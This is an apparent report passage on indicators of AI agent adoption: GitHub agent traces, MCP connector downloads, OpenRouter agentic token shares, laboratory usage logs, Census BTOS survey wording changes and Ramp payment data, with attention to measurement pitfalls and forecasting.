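Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 projects for these names and files in *Agentic Much?* (2026), and found traces in 22% of them in February 2026, with a high estimate of 29%. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), repeated the analysis in April and added projects created after 29 August 2025, each with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"). The October figures below come from the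 same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

| Date | Projects | Share with traces of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Sample of GitHub projects | 15–19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 128,018 | 22–29% |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 older projects | 26–33% |
| Early April 2026 | 12,794 newer projects | 72–76% |

The lower figure in each range counts only projects with visible traces, and the upper figure adds an estimate of hidden use. Among the older projects that had agent files in April, 65% also had commits bearing an agent's name. Another 15,015 projects had such commits but no agent files. If the same percentage applies to projects that used agents but had no agent files, there were about 23,200 of them. Nobody knows whether it does, and a team that keeps its agent files private may also be more likely to remove agents' names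 from its commits.

Newer projects also used agents more heavily. Among projects with both agent files and labelled commits, 52% of the newer ones had an agent's name on more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 26% of the older ones.

Because of the gap between old and new projects, a change in the mix of projects sampled can move the total even if neither group changes its behaviour. This is called a composition shift. For example, pooling the two April samples would raise the lower estimate from 26% to 31% without any change in the older projects. A very large number of the newer projects are also about AI agents themselves, so they are better evidence of how much people who build agents use them than of how much other programmers do, such as those at a bank.

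Anyone can count these traces within hours of a commit, but the signatures are optional. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that stops it from signing commits. If Anthropic changed the default, the number of signed commits could fall overnight without any change in use. Comparing the signatures with the instruction files would help to detect this, since programmers who still used the agent would presumably keep updating its instructions. The share also includes projects that have given up on agents, because one signed commit from 2025 is enough to count a project as an adopter. It excludes private code, which is where most firms do their work.

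### Connectors and their downloads

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to calendars, databases and other outside systems. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which gives the agent one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending an email.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used these servers to study what agents do. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and a registry called Smithery. A language model checked whether each was real, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by occupation and by whether they let an agent observe, reason or act. Fourteen people labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model's observe-reason-act labels 81% of the time.

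Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Tools that act, rather than observe or reason, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools for controlling a browser or computer.

Downloads are a better sign of use than the number of tools. Commercial companies' official servers offered about 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Publishing a tool has become much easier, so the number of tools can grow even if demand doesn't. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

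Counts of available servers also vary by source. *ADR* (2026) cites a marketplace that listed more than 16,800 servers in 2025. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) cites a directory that listed just over 8,000 in August 2025.

Download counts are an imperfect measure of agent use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records. A download shows that a person or an automated script installed a server, but not that an agent used it. A company that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every test may download the same server thousands of times, while someone who switches on a ready-made connector inside a chatbot may not be counted. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

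A company can check its own computers for agents, but finding one installed doesn't show that anyone uses it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that MCP configuration files can show that an agent is installed even when it isn't running.

Some evidence suggests that connectors appear before similar commercial products. An unofficial connector for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool in April 2025 and OpenAI followed in August, which gives lead times of four and eight months. But a search of 19,388 servers will find some that came before a successful product. A proper test would also count the servers that no company copied, since each is a potential false alarm.

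The historical counts also reflect later changes to the servers. For servers created before October 2025, Stein recorded the tools as they stood on 1 October and dated them by the server's creation. A server created in January with two tools that had ten by October would add ten to January's total. A forecaster who wants the data as they stood each month needs to save a copy every month.

### Visits to websites and payments

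Websites log every request they receive. A company that runs agents can name the agent in each request, and a site can check whether the request came from the company's published internet addresses. A network that serves many sites could count requests from named agents every hour. The count would need to exclude crawlers that collect pages for search engines or AI training. It could also be much higher than the number of tasks, because one task can produce dozens of requests.

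An agent's name is only text, so another program can copy it. An agent that controls its owner's browser may look exactly like its owner to a website. Such visits have probably become more common, since general-purpose servers, which mostly control browsers and computers or run code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data. If sites block named agents, operators have a reason to drop the names, and labelled visits may fall while actual visits rise.

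Payments would be stronger evidence of use, because someone has to give an agent real money. Stein's count of servers able to execute payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This roughly matched the growth in tools of every kind, which rose 36-fold over the same period. The count also doesn't show whether agents used these servers to pay for anything.

Payments by agents are easiest to see on public blockchains, where each transfer is visible within minutes. The analyst still has to identify which accounts belong to agents, for instance by checking whether a transfer follows a protocol designed for them. One person can also send the same money back and forth between their own accounts to make a new service look busy. Excluding money that soon returns to the sender removes the simplest cases. If an agent instead uses its owner's bank card, the transaction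 may look like any other online purchase.

### Does software lead other occupations?

Computer and mathematical occupations employ about 1.8% of the world's workers, yet tools for them received 92% of the connector downloads when Stein grouped tools by occupation. Some of that gap arises because Stein counted downloads from package registries, which programmers are the most likely to use. The share for IT tools was about 80% on Smithery, which also records use of servers that need no download. On Comet, a browser agent from the AI company Perplexity, computer and mathematical work made up 30% of queries, which is still far above these occupations' share of workers.

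If software is an early sector, other occupations should follow the same path after a delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with areas such as self-driving and computer use, though often with weaker data. It found similar exponential growth at different levels. Suppose software's horizon is $R$ times that of another occupation, and both double every $D$ months. The other occupation is then behind by

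$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 R$$

If $D$ is 3.6 months, a tenfold gap means a delay of 12 months and a hundredfold gap means a delay of 24 months. These figures cover only capability, and checking and integration would add more time.

The calculation fails if software is improving faster than everything else, and there are signs that it is. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in both fields because laboratories can check answers automatically. If the other occupation's horizon is a tenth of software's and doubles every seven months instead, it will take 23 months to reach software's present level, and software will have advanced much further by then.

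A better test would compare occupations for which the possible explanations imply different results. Reconciling a company's accounts is not programming, but a computer can check much of the result. Choosing which software product to build is work within the software industry, but it takes months to find out whether the choice was right. If agents spread to account reconciliation before product planning, ease of checking matters more than belonging to the software industry. The spread of agents in software would then be a useful guide to their spread in bookkeeping, but a poor guide to their spread in management or social work.

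The test requires data on who uses an agent as well as what the agent does. Tools for business management, finance and customer service make up 18% of those in Stein's collection, and their servers account for 5% of downloads. An accountant installing one of these servers would be evidence that agents are spreading beyond software, but the download count doesn't distinguish accountants from programmers who install the same server to build an accounting app. OpenAI's finding that Codex grew fastest among non-developers is more direct evidence of this spread, although it covers one company's product over a few months.

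## Usage records held by AI companies

Most of the work that firms give to agents leaves no public trace because it happens in private code and internal systems. The companies that run the models have a fuller record. An agent's software sends a request to a model to work out each next step, and the company running the model logs the request to bill the customer.

### From a request to an indicator

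A log entry usually contains the account, the model, the time, the price, and the number of tokens the model read and wrote. It can also show whether the response ended in a tool call, which is an instruction to do something outside the model, such as run code or open a file. To make an indicator, an analyst chooses what to count, sorts the entries by type of work, and adds them up, and each step can change the result.

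AI companies struggle to count the jobs that agents do, because one job can involve dozens of requests and the company often can't tell which ones belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore counts individual tool calls by customers who connect their own software to the company's model, Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 calls in the sample. Its share of jobs was probably lower, because a coding job might involve 100 calls and a restaurant booking only five.

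A language model usually sorts the records. For the January edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) noted that Claude Code splits a job into smaller requests, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. Records from a single product can also mislead. In the same edition, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on the Claude.ai website between November 2025 and February 2026. Part of this apparent increase in variety came from coding work moving to Claude Code.

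The result also depends on how usage is added up across people. Johnston and colleagues found that, among engineers in organisations outside OpenAI, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. The lower figure gives each engineer equal weight, including the many who never open Codex, while the higher one mostly reflects the heaviest users. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

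### The OpenRouter series

The company OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to more than 400 AI models from many suppliers. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used its records to build a monthly series of agentic tokens, meaning tokens in responses that end by calling an external tool. This definition is approximate. It leaves out an agent's closing message to its user, which contains no tool call, and includes the tokens a chatbot produces when it looks up the weather.

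| Month | Agentic share | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Ordinary tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 2.22 |
| April 2025 | 7.2% | 0.60 | 7.69 |
| May 2025 | 15.4% | 1.51 | 8.35 |
| June 2025 | 8.5% | 0.82 | 8.86 |
| September 2025 | 8.5% | 1.82 | 19.60 |
| October 2025 | 10.3% | 2.29 | 20.06 |
| November 2025 | 11.8% | 3.15 | 23.41 |
| December 2025 | 21.5% | 5.60 | 20.41 |
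| March 2026 | 50.6% | 38.90 | 37.99 |
| June 2026 | 63.8% | 120.16 | 68.18 |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 76.8% | 371.10 | 112.16 |

By May 2025, the agentic share had at least doubled every month since January, and extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 30% for June. Instead, agentic tokens fell by almost half in June while ordinary tokens kept rising, and the share did not pass its May level until December. A few heavy customers arriving and then leaving could have caused this.

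Weekly figures are noisier still. Weekly growth in agentic tokens averaged about 10% between June 2025 and September 2026, with a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 36%. Borri and colleagues split the series between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones such as Claude. If a general shift to agents drove the weekly changes, growth in the two groups should rise and fall together, but the correlation was only 0.04. Most of the weekly movement therefore probably has narrower causes, such as the release of a particular model.

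### A turning point in autumn 2025?

On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 and a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agentic share on OpenRouter had stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% since June. It rose in October and every month after, so the release looks like a turning point.

Token volumes suggest that agentic use accelerated later. Agentic tokens grew by 35% in August, 40% in September, 26% in October and 38% in November, so their growth did not speed up in the two months after Claude Code 2.0 was released. Their share rose in October mainly because growth in ordinary tokens fell from 43% in September to 2%. Agentic tokens grew by 78% in December, shortly after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and more than doubled in February. Claude Code 2.0 may have contributed after a delay, but several releases came too close together to separate their effects using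 one series. Many Claude Code users also connect directly to Anthropic, so OpenRouter would not record their requests.

An observer would have struggled to recognise the take-off as it happened. A warning triggered whenever the agentic share doubled in a month would have occurred every month from February to May 2025 and never again, since the largest later rise was by a factor of 1.8. A warning triggered by each new record would also have occurred in those four months, but then not until December. The share is now becoming less useful as an indicator because it cannot exceed 100%, so from 76.8% it can grow by less than a third, however fast agents spread.

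OpenRouter also covers a small and unusual part of the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates its share of world token use at about 2%, comparing its roughly 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026 with a world total of perhaps 5 to 7 quadrillion. The world total is itself an estimate, based partly on Google's disclosure that it alone processed 3.2 quadrillion. By September, OpenRouter's monthly volume had quadrupled. Unless world use also quadrupled in those four months, some of that growth came from customers moving to OpenRouter. Its customers are probably disproportionately developers, and the average account uses more than five models, which would be unusual for someone doing ordinary office work.

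### Tokens and completed work

Total tokens are the product of three quantities:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{tasks} \times \frac{\text{requests}}{\text{task}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{request}}$$

Only the number of tasks comes close to what most people mean by work, and the other two terms vary widely. OpenRouter classified about 0.1% of its requests between mid-June and mid-October 2026. Borri and colleagues report that coding requests used an average of 61,007 tokens, agent requests 48,282, and all other requests 9,477. Coding and agent requests used two-thirds of the tokens, which at those averages means they were only about a quarter of the requests.

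The classifier labelled a third of the tokens as agent tasks. The agentic share measured by tool calls was about twice that, between 64% and 77% from June to September. Coding agents call tools constantly, but the classifier puts coding in its own category, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Agents use so many tokens partly because a model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software typically sends the history of the job again at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000 more. Over $n$ steps, the model reads

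$$5{,}000\,n + 1{,}000\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. In the following invented case, a firm replaces an agent that repairs a software fault in 10 steps with one that checks its work more often and takes 20.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired in a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps per repair | 10 | 20 |
| Tokens read per repair | 95,000 | 290,000 |
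| Tokens read in the month | 95 million | 290 million |

A firm's token use can triple while the number of faults it repairs stays the same. Many of these tokens are repeated text, which suppliers can store and usually charge less to process. In Borri and colleagues' study of stock returns, repeated text rose to between two-fifths and half of all OpenRouter's tokens by April 2026. Spending is therefore a useful check on token counts, and the agentic share of spending rose more slowly than the agentic share of tokens.

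A real upgrade had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 74 million output tokens to complete tests run by the AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, compared with about 25 million for Sonnet 4.5, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The answers improved, with the score rising from 43 to 51, but the number of test questions was the same, so anyone measuring work by tokens would have concluded that it had tripled.

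The number of tokens used is somewhat related to the value of the work. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer can still be valuable, such as when a pharmacist asks whether two drugs interact.

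### What the laboratories publish

In OpenAI's study of organisations, Chatterji and colleagues tracked weekly messages, active users and output tokens for customers who adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. Adoption means paying for a centrally managed workspace, so the comparison of public companies counts a firm that uses only another supplier's AI as a non-adopter. The researchers also examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations with usable job titles and found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior staff. The messages came from six months after each organisation adopted, which avoids comparing new customers with those who have had years to practise.

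OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which covers business customers more broadly, puts Codex's share of their output tokens in June 2026 at 64%, close to the figure from Johnston and colleagues. Customers in the top tenth by tokens per active user produced 8.3 times as many as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI reselects the top tenth each month, so the widening gap does not track a fixed group of firms. One very large project in June can put a firm in the top tenth for that month alone.

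OpenAI also reports that weekly Codex users in legal jobs had grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Such multiples depend heavily on the starting number. If 10 lawyers and 10,000 engineers had used Codex in February, this growth would have added 1,070 lawyers and 40,000 engineers.

Johnston and colleagues tried to measure how ambitious people's requests to Codex are. They used a classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of individual users. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. This share is sensitive to how often people use Codex. If one request in a hundred is that large, a user who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one, and a user who makes 30 has a 26%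 chance.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users may be part of the reason for the fall, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers generated as many turns as existing users but no very long ones, the 99.9th percentile of all turns would be the 99.8th percentile of existing users' turns, so it would fall even if nobody had changed how they worked.

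Another of Anthropic's measures, the "automation" share, is the proportion of conversations in which people hand over a task with little further input. Despite its name, it does not measure the use of agents. In November 2025, shortly before agentic tokens rose sharply on OpenRouter, the automation share on Claude.ai was falling. The Decoder points out that the data did not track agents separately.

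Perplexity has published two studies of how people use its agents. According to Johnston and colleagues, the 2025 study found that people used its browser agent for shopping, travel, learning and careers as well as productivity. The 2026 study compared Perplexity's search product with Computer, its more autonomous agent, on matched tasks. Computer did substantially more of the work and reduced completion time. An unmatched comparison could have been misleading, because people may save their hardest tasks for the agent.

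The companies collect these data continuously, but outsiders often see them months later. The OpenRouter series published on 24 November covered usage only to late September, and the August version of Chatterji and colleagues' study had data only to March. Johnston and colleagues published sooner, in June 2026, with data up to 11 June. Methods also change between releases. Anthropic sampled more often and introduced a new classifier for its June edition, so forecasters need to check whether a difference between editions is due only to a change in method.

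### Sorting chats into occupations

Many researchers want to know which occupations use AI, but the logs rarely record a user's job. They usually classify each chat as a task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, then assign it to the occupations that list that task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, argue that this procedure puts too many chats into generic activities and is likely to assign them to the wrong occupations.

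The study compared chat logs with a survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The survey ran in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each. About 13,900 of the respondents had jobs. The survey identifies each worker's occupation and lists the ten most important tasks in that occupation. The worker marks the tasks they do and those for which they regularly use generative AI.

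Even perfect classification would not make a task's share of chats a measure of adoption. If $\omega_t$ is the share of all work that consists of task $t$, $a_t$ is the adoption rate for that task, and $n_t$ is the number of chats needed each time, then the task's share of chats is

$$c_t = \frac{\omega_t\,a_t\,n_t}{\sum_s \omega_s\,a_s\,n_s}$$

Suppose drafting reports and fixing code are equally common tasks. Half of the people who draft reports use AI, with two chats per report, while a quarter of those who fix code use it, with 12 chats per fix. Fixing code then produces three times as many chats, although its adoption rate is half as high. With agents, the number of chats per task ($n_t$) can also change whenever a company updates its product.

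Classifying chats by task adds a further error. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing data. In O*NET this belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise", but a classifier given only the chat may assign it to a task about finding trends in data, which O*NET does not list for economics professors. Similarly, 15.1% of OpenAI's chats were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", a task O*NET lists for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Other workers edit too, but O*NET includes their editing in larger tasks such as preparing reports.

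Across 332 tasks, the survey's distribution of AI use had a correlation of 0.11 with OpenAI's logs, 0.10 with Microsoft's and 0.34 with Anthropic's. The three companies' logs were also only weakly correlated with one another, at 0.38 or less. The ten largest tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the logs but only 22% in the survey.

The logs match the survey better than these correlations suggest. One task accounts for at least half of the squared disagreement between the survey and each log, and rank correlations are higher, from 0.35 to 0.57. When Bick and colleagues grouped the tasks into 37 broader categories, the correlation with OpenAI's logs rose to 0.54, although the correlation with Microsoft's reached only 0.21. Writing was also the most common basic activity in both OpenAI's data and earlier rounds of their survey. The logs therefore seem better at showing what people do with AI than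 which occupations they belong to. Differences in timing and coverage also explain some of the gap. The Anthropic data came from a March 2025 release, before the survey began asking about tasks, and both the OpenAI and Anthropic data left out employers' accounts.

TechInformed describes a later OpenAI study of more than 800,000 work messages, in which almost 17% involved tasks associated with someone else's occupation. The figure exceeded 40% once OpenAI removed generic activities such as writing and scheduling. These percentages imply that well over half of the messages were generic, and that excluding such messages can more than double a headline result.

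### What linked surveys add

A survey can include people who do not use AI and so never appear in usage logs. Bick and colleagues found that the task explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raised this to 44%. Some people use AI for nearly all their tasks while colleagues with the same tasks do not, and counting chats by task cannot show this difference.

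Linking usage logs to a survey adds users' job titles, which the logs lack, while keeping the detail of actual use. Anthropic did this for about 9,700 Claude users, with up to 20 sessions each from mid-May to early June 2026. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things. Whatever the reason, an analyst who inferred users' jobs from the logs alone would have missed most of the managers.

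The linked sample excludes people who do not use Claude and those with fewer than five sessions. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. Researchers can use the sample to study how software developers' expectations relate to the way they use Claude, but not to estimate how many insurance clerks have started using agents.

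### Have usage records predicted anything?

In the most direct test so far, Borri and colleagues found that firms whose share prices moved more closely with growth in agentic tokens tended to have slower growth in job advertisements afterwards. This is evidence for a measure that combines the token series with investors' judgments. It does not show that a rise in OpenRouter's tokens predicts a rise in the share of firms using agents. A national test would have little statistical power because the data contain only one take-off.

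Some evidence suggests that adoption comes before broader use. Bick and colleagues found that, among workers who used generative AI, those who had already used it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than those who had not. The difference is about 9% of the number of tasks an average worker performs, and the comparison holds occupation and number of tasks constant. But early users may simply be keener, and the result covers generative AI of all kinds, not just agents.

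OpenAI describes its own employees' use as a leading indicator for other organisations. By January 2026, its engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while the share in the legal and recruiting teams was close to zero. That share reached about 20% by early April and about 75% a month later. Engineers led by several months. OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex at the time, so the delay could be much longer elsewhere.

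Johnston and colleagues say that outside organisations in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI did in the second half of 2025. If they follow OpenAI's path, Codex's share of the average outside engineer's tokens should pass half, and the share among legal staff should climb steeply some months later. OpenAI could test this forecast by publishing it now and comparing it with customers' records over the next year. Outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI for the result, because they cannot see the logs. The forecast would also need to be more accurate than a simple extrapolation of each group's recent growth.

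## Surveys and payment records

An AI company's logs cover only its own customers. Estimating the share of all firms that use AI requires surveying a random sample of firms, including those that use none. The US Census Bureau does this every two weeks through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which is a direct attempt at a leading indicator.

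### How BTOS works

The U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into six panels of about 200,000, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. Businesses report whether they used AI in the previous two weeks and whether they think they will be using it during the next six months. Results come out quickly, with figures for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 appearing on 22 October.

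Answering is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the response rate in the winter of 2025–26 at about 10%. The Bureau weights the answers to allow for differences in response between states, sectors and sizes of firm, but the weights can't correct for differences between firms of the same size in the same state and sector. If firms that like new software are more willing to fill in an online form, measured use will be too high in every survey, though the change from one survey to the next may be about right.

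### Do firms predict their own use?

Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms' answers implied 22% would use it within six months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every national figure since then. Use averaged 21.1% from May to July 2026, six months after those surveys, so the firms' forecast was about one point too high.

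But simple forecasts also did well. Poleg estimated in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that use rose by 4.4 percentage points a year from August 2024 to October 2025. Allen (2026) calculated in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Applying either rate to the winter average gives a forecast without a survey question about the future.

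| Method | Forecast for May–July 2026 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.9% | −3.3 |
| Rise of 4.4 points a year | 20.1% | −1.1 |
| Firms' own expectations | 22% | +0.9 |
| Growth of 68% a year | 23.1% | +2.0 |

Firms' expectations were much more accurate than a forecast of no change, but a straight-line forecast was almost as accurate as the firms. The result also depends on which dates the figures refer to. A poster on the same research dates the 18% to April 2026 and the 22% to the following autumn. Use was almost 24% by late September, so with those dates the firms' forecast would have been about two points too low. The earlier dates fit better, since use was already close to 20% in April.

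Firms' later expectations of AI use were too low, whichever dates are used for the comparison. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, when 17% to 20% of firms used AI and 20% to 23% expected to. Firms as a group seem to have predicted a rise of about three points throughout. Use rose by 2.8 to 4.0 points in the six months after the December and January surveys, but by 4.7 to 5.0 points in the six months after the surveys from February to early April, and reached 24.6% by 4 October. Firms apparently did not foresee this acceleration, which forecasters would most have wanted to know about in advance.

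National totals can also hide mistakes by individual firms. If 40 of 1,000 firms plan to start using AI, but only 20 of them do and 20 others start without having planned to, the predicted total is right even though only half of the new adopters were identified in advance. Because businesses stay in the survey for a year, the Bureau could compare each firm's expectation with its answer 24 weeks later. It could also compare expected and actual use by sector. In spring 2026, about 34% of firms in finance and insurance used AI and 39% expected to, compared with 14% and 17% in retail. If use then rose more in the sectors that expected larger rises, the question would have some value beyond predicting the national trend.

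### The question changed in November 2025

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's tests of this wording. Some respondents thought the question did not apply to them, because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned using AI for hiring or accounting. From 17 November 2025, the Bureau asked about use "in any of its business functions".

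*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18% when the survey's wording changed. The last figure under the old wording and the first under the new one are six weeks apart because a government shutdown interrupted the survey. At 4.4 percentage points a year, use would have risen by about half a point in that time, so almost all of the jump came from the new wording.

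Joining the two series exaggerates the growth in business use of AI. Allen's figures imply that use was about 9.6% in September 2025, and it was 23.8% a year later, an apparent increase of almost 150%. Within the new series, use rose by 42% in 46 weeks. The joined series would also create a false lead, because business use would seem to jump a month before agentic tokens on OpenRouter took off in December 2025.

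Comparing sectors would not remove the problem, because the size of the jump differed between them. Allen looked at five large industries and found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing when the question changed. A regression that compares sectors would therefore show AI adoption growing much faster in manufacturing, even if only the question had changed.

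The Bureau could avoid this with an overlap sample, putting the old question to a random half of the panel and the new question to the other half for a few surveys. A typical survey brings in about 20,000 responses, so each half would have about 10,000, and the gap between the wordings would have a standard error of about half a percentage point. After one short overlap, analysts would still have to choose how to adjust older figures. Suppose the old wording gives 10% and the new one 17.5%. An analyst converting an earlier figure of 5.7% could add 7.5 points and get 13.2%, or multiply by 1.75 and get 10.0%. The Bureau could tell which is closer only if the overlap lasted until use had risen noticeably.

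Without an overlap, it is safest to treat the figures as two separate series and never calculate a change across the break, though this leaves the new series with a short history. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the new wording because it meant starting again.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). From 19 October, the Census Bureau's questionnaire therefore asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and the Bureau cited Executive Order 14434 for the change (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*,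 2026).

The examples in the question have also changed since the November 2025 wording that Willison quotes. The earlier list was technical and included machine learning and voice recognition, while the new one includes marketing, coding and forecasting. Everyday examples might remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, but some respondents might hesitate to call an email assistant "super intelligence".

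So far the series does not seem to have broken. Use was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one. It is better to compare each panel with its own answers 12 weeks earlier. On that measure use rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points, within the range of the four previous 12-week changes (2.1 to 3.2 points). These figures could easily hide an effect of half a point, and the changes in name and examples may have offset each other. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If the Bureau puts that definition in its questionnaire, the answers could change again.

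### The apparent slowdown of 2025

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a BTOS chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". In the chart, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees peaked at around 14% in July and then fell to about 12%. Each point was an average of six surveys, a sensible way to smooth BTOS because it includes every panel once.

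Even after smoothing, the sample was small enough that chance could account for part of the fall. By Allen's count, firms of that size provide 2.2% of BTOS responses, or about 440 per survey. The standard error is about 1.6 points for one survey and 0.7 points for an average of six, before allowing for the weights. A change in the mix of firms may also explain some of the fall. The Bureau replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, about when the line turned down, and for the next several surveys each average combined firms from the old and new samples. The nonresponse weights put all firms with 20 or more employees in one group, so they would not have kept the mix of very large firms constant.

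In June, Mousicos (2025) had already reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that a payment index from Ramp was flattening after ten months of growth. Allen also found that growth in the BTOS figures slowed in the second quarter in most industries studied, though not in finance. Growth may really have paused for a few months, but there was no lasting decline.

By October 2026, the six-survey average for firms with 250 or more employees was 40.7%. The wording probably explains most of the difference from the 12% in Apollo's chart. In the new series, which gives a fairer comparison, the average rose from about 30% in February. Anyone who took the chart as a warning that large firms were giving up on AI would have raised a false alarm.

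### What a payment shows

Ramp provides corporate cards, so it can see what its customers buy. Its AI Index is the share of businesses in its sample that pay for an AI product or service in a given month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index covers more than 85,000 businesses and stood at 55.9% in September 2026. The BTOS estimate of AI use that month was about 24%.

The index counts payments, so it doesn't depend on how survey questions are worded or interpreted. But a firm can pay for a subscription it doesn't use, or use AI without paying for it separately. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. In December 2025, only 4.3% of businesses in the index paid Google for AI. Ramp thinks this figure is too low because many firms get Google's Gemini at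 no extra charge with their office software. If a firm cancels its only paid chatbot and switches to Gemini this way, the index will count it as having stopped using AI.

Ramp's customers are not a random sample either. They are probably more comfortable with new software than the average firm, and the index could move simply because Ramp signs up a different kind of customer. The index also depends on which suppliers it counts. The share of businesses paying OpenAI levelled off after most of 2025, so an index based on OpenAI alone would have shown a plateau, even though Anthropic's share grew faster in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's.

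Payment measures also differ in how they treat firms that stop paying. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* draws on 4.6 million firms between 2019 and 2025, and counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service. If ten firms each paid for a tool for one month, one after another, this cumulative measure would reach ten, while a measure of firms paying in a given month would never rise above one. Only the monthly measure could show that firms were trying AI and giving it up.

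Payment records show little sign of giving earlier warning than BTOS. Ramp published its October figures on 11 November, so its publication lag is about the same as that of BTOS. Its index also flattened at about the same time as BTOS in 2025, although one episode is not enough to establish which usually moves first.

Spending can be a better indicator of how intensively customers use AI. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October 2026. Prices affect that figure, so slow growth in spending does not necessarily mean slow growth in use.

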